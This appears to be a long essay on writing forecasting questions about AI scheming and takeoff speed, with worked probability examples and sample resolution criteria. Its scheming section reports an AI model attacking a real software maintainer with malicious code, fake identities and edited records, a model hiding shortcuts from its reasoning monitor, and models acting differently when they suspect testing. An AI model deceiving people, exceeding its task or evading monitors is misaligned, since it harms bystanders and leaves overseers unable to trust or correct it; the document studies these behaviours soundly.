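Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal a motive. A written plan to behave well until people stop watching would be strong evidence of scheming, but the absence of such a plan would be much weaker evidence against it, because written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. Models often switched to the hinted answer, usually without mentioning the hint.

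Researchers can also look for evidence of scheming in a model's internal computations, rather than relying on what the model writes. However, they would need to test a detector for plans to gain power on models known to scheme, and outsiders usually can't inspect the internals of a company's best models.

An expert panel can weigh all this evidence and apply Carlsmith's definition directly, but forecasters would then have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as the facts. Summerfield and colleagues also warn that a small, close-knit group writes most papers on scheming, which creates a risk of groupthink. Adding a skeptic to the panel and requiring four votes out of five would guard against a hasty yes, but the panel might then never resolve the question as yes.

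The criterion must also specify which models count. If each of twenty models independently has a 5 percent chance of being caught scheming, the chance that at least one is caught is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A criterion that counts "any leading model" can therefore turn an unlikely event into a near-even one. Naming one model avoids this, but that model may be obsolete before anyone finishes testing it.

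Ordinary use matters most, but evidence from it is rare and often confidential. Tests provide many comparable runs, though they may be unrealistic. The required rate of misbehavior needs equal care, because if one instance is enough for a yes, the answer depends heavily on how long people keep testing. A model that misbehaves on average once in 300 runs has a 28 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs, and a 96 percent chance in 1,000.

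Developers know the most about their models, but they have an interest in the verdict. A government institute or an independent group such as METR has less at stake, but needs the developer's permission to see full records. One solution is to have the developer supply the evidence and somebody else reach the verdict.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5, in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created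 fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a setup error made the task look impossible by permitted means, but similar behavior also occurred in runs without that error.

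Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

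The model often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the models probably did it to complete the task, though they acknowledge that this is hard to establish.

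They then gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, in 0.3 percent. Six of the eight models would meet a criterion that required a single instance, but only two would meet a criterion that required a rate of 10 percent.

The other case is a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, which Dragan and Popa described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while missing a larger share of them.

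Here is how four draft criteria would apply to the two cases:

| Draft criterion | July test incident | Google's training run |
|---|---|---|
| A model goes beyond what its task allows and hides this from someone | Yes | Unclear |
| A model does so knowing that it will harm a real person | Unclear | No |
| A model's written reasoning contains a plan to gain power later | No | No |
| Most of a panel finds that a model meets Carlsmith's definition | Very likely no | Very likely no |

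Under the first draft, the fake identities are enough to resolve the question yes. Google's case is unclear because leaving something out isn't always hiding it. Before the penalty, the model already took some shortcuts without mentioning them, so if every omission counted, the question would have resolved yes from the start. The second draft fails on the word "knowing". Mythos 5 gave one answer about the maintainer when researchers asked and acted on another during the task, and the draft doesn't specify which shows what the model knew.

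The last two drafts resolve to no in both cases because finishing a task or avoiding a penalty is not a plan to gain power. The models could still be scheming in Carlsmith's sense. A clean record of written reasoning would be even weaker evidence against scheming after the penalty in Google's run than before it, so a criterion that relies on such records should require developers to disclose any training that penalized what a model wrote.

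### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned one much more often and attacked much less. The researchers could not determine whether these later models are better behaved or only better at recognizing tests.

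Models probably suspect a test more often than their written reasoning shows. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes research that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model, in which tools for reading the model's internal computations indicated that it suspected a test without writing this down in about 29 percent of transcripts. A schemer that misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test would still reveal itself fairly often, but a more cautious one would wait until it was sure that nobody was watching, and a test can rarely make it sure.

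Models can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release) that reports reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal, real-world traffic. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of AISI's simulated runs. Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A question should state this rule, or every yes resolution will lead to a dispute over what the model believed.

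A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. A model that thinks its target is fake may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, and one that thinks researchers are checking its behavior may hold back. AISI cited the second possibility as a reason not to conclude from its sabotage tests that newer models would never undermine safety work.

### Critics of scheming research

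Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. In Nim's longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, he begged repeatedly for an orange.

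They see similar faults in work on AI, including reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 deceived a gig worker by pretending to be blind, but people who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using the gig-work website and had browsed it for the model.

Some experiments also lack control conditions. Researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and a note that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the original result shows only that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behavior.

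They also object to reading human intent into a model's behavior. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but the model might just have played badly. Words such as "pretending" suggest a stable character behind the act, but a language model can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster well without being likely to commit crimes.

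Some of the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticize for relying on anecdotes had already answered that charge. A study of insider trading by an AI presented its single example as proof that such deception can occur, and made no claim about how often it does. That is a fair defense, but the example doesn't help someone who has to estimate how likely such deception is. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their objections don't apply to every paper, and that scheming may be a serious risk.

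The July incident and the study that followed answer more of the criticism. The maintainer was a real person, and nobody had written a story to lure the model toward him. Järviniemi and colleagues reported rates across several models and changed the information in the replays step by step, which is much closer to a controlled experiment than a striking transcript is. They based the phrase "motivated reasoning" on a count of invalid arguments that all pointed the same way. The objection about intent is harder to answer, because they inferred the motive largely from the model's own words, which they admit they can't verify. A criterion based on Carlsmith's definition therefore needs a control for motive as well as a measure of behavior.

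### A complete question

One such control compares tasks that offer a chance to gain power with otherwise similar tasks that offer only a forbidden shortcut. A model that breaks rules just to finish its work should do so about equally often in both kinds of task. Researchers can also vary whether people seem to be watching. Neither comparison proves a motive, so the question below also requires direct evidence of a plan.

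The question becomes void if nobody has shown that the tests can catch schemers, because a no would then be weak evidence against scheming. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three models is scheming, expects the tests to catch 60 percent of schemers, and thinks the panel would accept 80 percent of those findings. Ignoring false alarms, the forecaster should put the chance of a yes at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent. METR and AISI would have to agree to run the tests, and the companies would have to provide access.

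> Will a panel conclude by June 30, 2028 that at least one of three leading AI models was scheming? On July 1, 2027, METR will name the most capable general-purpose model that each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offers to the public. A model is scheming if it performs well in training or testing in substantial part so that it or other AI systems can gain power later. Trying to finish a task or earn a good grade does not count, nor does scheming that anyone instructed the model to do or deliberately trained into it. METR and AISI will run each model at least 500 times on simulated tasks that offer a forbidden way to gain lasting power, such as disabling the model's monitoring, and the same number of times on matching tasks in which the forbidden action is only a shortcut. In each set, half the runs will contain signs that people are watching, and half will contain signs that nobody is. The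 answer is yes if at least four of five judges find that the same model met two conditions. First, it took the forbidden route to power at least 5 percentage points more often when nobody seemed to be watching, and this gap was at least twice as large as the gap for shortcuts. Second, its written reasoning or internal computations show that it behaved well elsewhere in order to gain power later. A statement by the model that it is in a simulation does not cancel either finding. METR and AISI will each appoint two judges, and those four will choose a fifth who has published criticism of scheming research. The judges will see complete records, including a list of any training that penalized what the models wrote in their reasoning. The question is void if a company refuses access to its model, or if METR and AISI do not first show that their methods catch at least 60 percent of a set of models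 that other researchers have trained to scheme and wrongly flag at most 5 percent of a set of ordinary models. In every other case without four votes for yes by the deadline, the answer is no.

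## Writing resolution criteria for takeoff speed

Unlike scheming, which an AI would try to hide, an AI takeoff would eventually be obvious to everyone. Its speed is still hard to define, because AI may improve quickly on one measure and barely at all on another. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of an AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. A question about takeoff speed has to specify what is growing and when the measured period starts and ends.

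### Doubling the world's output

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed a criterion based on world output. Under this criterion, takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) − 1). The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

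The table gives yearly growth in two invented histories.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 4% | 8% | 14% | 22% | 32% | 45% | 65% | 100% |
| Abrupt | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 100% |

In the gradual history, output grows 2.7-fold over years 3 to 6, before the one-year doubling in year 8, so the takeoff is slow. In the abrupt history, output grows by only 45 percent over years 4 to 7, so the takeoff is fast. Output also nearly triples over years 5 to 8 of the abrupt history, but only because that period includes the one-year doubling in year 8. Unless output falls in the surrounding years, every one-year doubling is part of a four-year doubling. The rule must therefore require the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins, or every takeoff will count as slow.

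People whose forecasts for powerful AI differ by decades can all use this criterion, because it doesn't name a year. Companies can't improve the result by training their models for a test. The criterion also tracks how much warning people get, which matters for safety. A four-year doubling would give governments several years of plainly abnormal growth in which to react.

The drawback is that the answer comes late. If output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, a four-year doubling that ends in 2028 would need growth of about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. The question also needs a deadline and a third possible answer, "no takeoff yet", because otherwise it would never resolve if growth didn't speed up.

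Economic statistics may also fail during a fast takeoff, when they matter most. Statistical offices publish yearly figures months after the year ends and revise them later. In a year when the economy doubled, they would have to value many products that didn't exist the year before, and their choice of method could determine whether they reported growth of 80 or 120 percent. Output figures mostly count what people pay for. If an AI does a lawyer's $500 job for a few cents, measured output can fall even though the client is better off.

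Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, raised a deeper objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has little effect if approval still takes months. Yudkowsky was happy to predict that no four-year doubling of the economy would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI transforming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling.

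Until that happened, Yudkowsky and someone who expects AI never to have much effect would predict nearly the same growth figures, so no matter how many ordinary years passed, the data could not show which of them was right. A completed four-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but if he were right, nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

Part of this dispute is about whether gradual technical progress leads to gradual effects. Christiano expected slightly weaker AI systems to come before the most powerful ones and to have large effects of their own. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He also pointed out that some measure always changes smoothly. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. A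 takeoff could therefore be gradual inside an AI company and abrupt everywhere else, and Christiano's criterion would measure only the abrupt change outside the company.

### Milestones inside a company

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones in AI research instead. One is the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, which a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define two others roughly as follows:

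- An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The wording of the last definition varies. In November, Lifland and colleagues also described TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI might match the best experts at 98 percent of tasks and still be unable to automate many whole jobs, so a question writer has to choose one version and specify how much counts as "virtually all."

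The definitions of an automated coder and an SAR both depend on a choice that no company will face. Asking managers what they would choose doesn't solve the problem, because they have reasons to exaggerate their AI's abilities when talking to investors and to play them down when talking to regulators and their own employees.

The closest observable test for an SAR is a contest in which a company would give the same research problems and computing budget to a team of AI researchers and a team of leading human researchers who may not use AI. Judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced them. The contest would be slow and expensive, since good research takes people months, and a company may be unwilling to spare the people or the computers.

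*Uplift*, how many times faster people work with AI than without it, takes less effort to estimate. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues treated a coding uplift of 20 as the arrival of an automated coder. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, so uplift minus 1 had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the arrival in May 2028.

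The date depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 moves the arrival date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Staff surveys are an especially poor source for a criterion. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

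### Twice as fast as what?

A criterion can also use the pace of progress itself, as Anthropic's safety policy does. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" when its AI is improving, or is about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change.

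Anthropic wrote this rule down in advance and included a number, but people still disagreed about whether the company had met it. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thought the company had already met it. A question about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold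 by October could easily have resolved no if the company were the judge and yes if METR were.

"Twice as fast" also means different things depending on what is speeding up. Cotra works backward from a doubling of overall progress. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast to double the total, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause.

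Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, so speeding up discovery by a factor of 2 to 3 through labor alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. In informal reports, the company's staff put the figure at about 12.

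In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A loosely worded question such as "Will AI double the speed of AI research?" could then resolve yes even though AI models were improving only slightly faster.

### A surprise within three months

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. The table gives two authors' medians for an automated coder.

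| Author | Start of 2026 | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

These forecasts are hard to test directly. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance of one by October 2070, 43 years later. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of an SAR before 2029. Nobody could score that forecast for more than two years unless an SAR arrived early, and because its odds are even, the result could favor a rival forecast by at most 2 to 1.

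According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff investigated Anthropic on site from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reproduces a chart showing yearly gains of about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 points afterward. METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster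 growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speedup, which nearly matches a simple calculation. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Their estimate put the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on measurable quantities was running at only about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

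Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of such a speedup at just under 4 percent. A rival forecaster who had said 40 percent would have beaten it by more than 10 to 1, and the prediction took less than three months to check.

The authors published their revised forecast of an SAR in 2027 on November 10. They used several methods, with these results:

| Method | When an SAR arrives |
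|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Run the August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 (median) |

The 35 to 65 percent range for TED-AI before 2028 comes from the same post, which has six authors. The project usually publishes a separate forecast for each author, so the range most likely runs from the lowest author's forecast to the highest, rather than being a shared estimate with a margin of error. If so, a tester should score each author separately. An author at 65 percent would get a Brier score of 0.12 if TED-AI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, and an author at 35 percent would get the reverse. Either outcome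 would favor one of these two authors over the other by at most 1.9 to 1.

A near-even forecast can come from a model that also makes sharp predictions about the next few months. Forecasters with such a model should publish those predictions along with the forecast, because they allow a much earlier and stronger test.

### How strong the test was

Odds of 10 to 1 overstate how decisive the November result is, because the model predicted the true speedup and METR could only estimate it. METR's ratio of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, partly depending on how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. If AI caused 80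 percent of an increase to 1.4, the speedup from AI would be only 1.32.

Suppose that a true speedup of at least 1.7 has a 4 percent chance, and that METR's method would detect it 80 percent of the time. If the method also reports one by mistake in 20 percent of other cases, the chance that a reported speedup is real is

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 14 percent

If mistakes occur in only 2 percent of other cases, the chance is 63 percent. A forecaster who wants a clean test should therefore predict the published estimate as well as the true value. In this example, someone who expected mistakes 20 percent of the time should have given METR's report a 22 percent chance. Doing so would have greatly reduced their loss when the report came out.

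Outsiders can't work out how often METR's method goes wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public data can't replace the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

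The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, is a likely cause. In Cotra's simple model, quadrupling that computing power would double the rate of discovery without any help from AI. If that happened, the figure of 1.7 is too high.

After the surprise, the authors kept the August model and its assumptions about how likely each input value was, but discarded the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate. This is sensible if the model is sound and the world happens to be one of its rarer cases. But the model had given this result a chance of less than 4 percent, so the model itself may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 90 percent sure that the model was sound, and thought that a 1.7-fold speedup would have a 30 percent chance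 if it wasn't. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should put the chance that the model is unsound at 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04), or 45 percent. The authors looked for reasons why the model had failed but came to no strong conclusions. They gave more weight to the general picture, in which simpler methods pointed to dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Tadepalli's main objection concerns the forecast for TED-AI, an AI that beats experts in every field. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research will speed up. They doubt that an SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI, because that would still require data from outside AI research. Suppose an author gives an SAR a 70 percent chance in 2027, and a 70 percent chance that TED-AI follows before the year ends. The chance of TED-AI that year is then 0.7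 × 0.7 = 49 percent. For someone who agrees about the SAR but gives the next step a 10 percent chance, it is 7 percent. METR's findings can bring the two closer on the SAR forecast without affecting their disagreement about the next step. Testing the next step would require predictions about work such as law or medicine, where good performance is harder to define.

### A checklist and a complete question

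A question about takeoff speed should settle six things before anyone makes a forecast:

- Quantity: what is growing, and compared with which period? AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own comparison was with a period of 19 months, and only for well-specified tasks.
- Source: who measures it, and by what method? The method needs to be fixed in advance, since METR's alternatives ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
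- Date: when does the measured period end, and when is the result due? An interim result helps if events later make measurement impossible.
- Fallback source: who measures it if the main source can't? Tests may stop being useful, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, so a research group can do this kind of analysis from outside the companies. But it may miss an acceleration that shows only in unreleased models.
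- Judge: who settles disputes? It should not be the company whose progress is in question.
- Deliberate slowdown: does it make the question void, or does the forecast have to allow for it? The choice matters, because a panel of forecasters gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI by a year or more, according to Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. If a slowdown makes the question void, it must cancel a yes as well as a no. Otherwise the results will lean toward yes.

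The question below sets the threshold at three times the old pace, because a threshold of two would be too close to METR's existing estimate and the answer might depend on small choices of method. For Anthropic, three times the old pace would be about 45 points a year on its index. Its present pace of 29 points is well short of that, so a yes would require further acceleration there or a comparable jump at another company. The question leaves out the cause of the acceleration, which METR could only guess at even with access to Anthropic's records.

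> In 2027, will at least one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improve its AI models at least three times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025? The measure is the average yearly gain of the company's best models, including unreleased ones, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By January 31, 2027, METR will publish the list of tests and the exact method for calculating both rates, and it will not change them afterward. METR will publish an interim estimate of each company's speedup for January to June by September 30, 2027, and a final estimate for the whole year by April 30, 2028. The final central estimate decides the answer, whatever its margin of error and whatever caused the change. If METR cannot publish a final estimate for a company, Epoch AI will calculate one from released models by the same method by June 30, 2028. If neither group does so, METR's interim estimate for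 that company decides. By January 31, 2027, METR and Epoch AI will together choose a judge who works for none of the three companies to settle any dispute. The question is void if no company has an estimate by June 30, 2028, or if at least two of the three companies spend 60 days or more of 2027 under a public commitment or a legal order not to train more capable models. Otherwise, the answer is yes if any company's deciding estimate is 3 or higher, and no if none is.

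## Choosing earlier questions on which rival views disagree

A question with excellent resolution criteria can still be useless for settling an argument if both sides expect the same answer, or if neither cares much what it is. Anyone testing a distant claim through nearer events therefore has to choose those events carefully.

The method starts with what each view implies about the next year or two. Two people who disagree about takeoff, for example, each give a probability for every event on a shared list. Each person also estimates how likely the distant claim would be if each event happened and if it didn't. The best questions are those on which their probabilities for the event differ widely and the answer would greatly change their estimates of the distant claim. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also recommends filling in one's own probabilities for a rival's list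 of events, since the rival may have thought of something important.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the main claim. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

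H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2029, and is considering two questions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR find that AI progress sped up again in 2027? | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
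| Will a company announce a superhuman AI researcher by March 2027? | 5% | 95% | 47.6% | 0.04 bits |

The calculation gives 1 − H(0.7) = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 for the first question and 1 − (0.05 × 0.286 + 0.95 × 0.998) = 0.04 for the second. An announcement would move the estimate much further than either answer to the first question, but 19 times out of 20 the answer will be no, and the estimate will barely move. The Brier score ranks the two questions the same way. Learning the first answer would lower the forecaster's expected score on the main claim from 0.25 to 0.21, while learning the second would lower it only to 0.24.

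A question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer together. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore also define the *value of discrimination*, or how much two people should expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more.

Ideally, two people disagree about the likely answer to the earlier question but agree about what each answer would mean for the main claim. Suppose both would put the main claim at 70 percent after a yes and at 10 percent after a no. If one thinks the chance of a yes is two in three and the other thinks it is one in six, they currently put the main claim at 50 and 20 percent. Either answer would bring them to the same estimate.

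### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such a question when they argued about AI takeoff in late 2021. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

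Christiano posted the terms in early 2022. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit of credit for having given that outcome twice as much probability (log₂ 2 = 1). If none did, Christiano would be ahead by 92/84, or about 1.1 to 1, which is about one-eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that people who had trusted both men equally should change their trust by these ratios. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

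Even at best, the bet was likely to provide little evidence about which man to trust. A reader who trusted both equally would have put the chance of a gold medal at 12 percent. Yudkowsky's share of that trust would rise to 67 percent after a gold medal and fall to 48 percent without one, so the expected information from the result was only about 0.01 bits.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had wanted a better bet. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk too, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano offered a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet early unless the world was about to end. Christiano was also uneasy about holding the more extreme position on the Olympiad and would have liked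 to be closer to 50 percent.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score by solving five of that year's six problems. Neither model solved the hardest problem, and Christiano had given an AI less than a 4 percent chance of doing so. He had said in advance that he would change his view less if an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

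The bet's wording also caused trouble. Christiano's version borrowed the time limits and other rules of an existing challenge for AI systems, while Yudkowsky had referred to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". One reader thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's version. Years earlier, a former judge of a similar contest had warned that winning gold might depend on which problems happened to be set. Software could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems by brute-force algebra, and on the 2015 problems a specialized program might have scored 35 points out of 42 with little general ability.

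The result is fair evidence that Yudkowsky had the better forecast of AI's progress in mathematics, but it is very little evidence about takeoff. Christiano's gradual takeoff is a claim about how the world economy grows before it doubles in a single year, and an AI that wins gold in 2025 is compatible with both a gradual and a sudden takeoff. Neither man derived his forecast from his view of takeoff, so the reader who moved from 50 to 67 percent on the bet had no good reason to move that far on takeoff.

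### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much more systematic search. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement.

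Skeptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Several people who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the debate, such as the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

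One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while a no would reassure the concerned group. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

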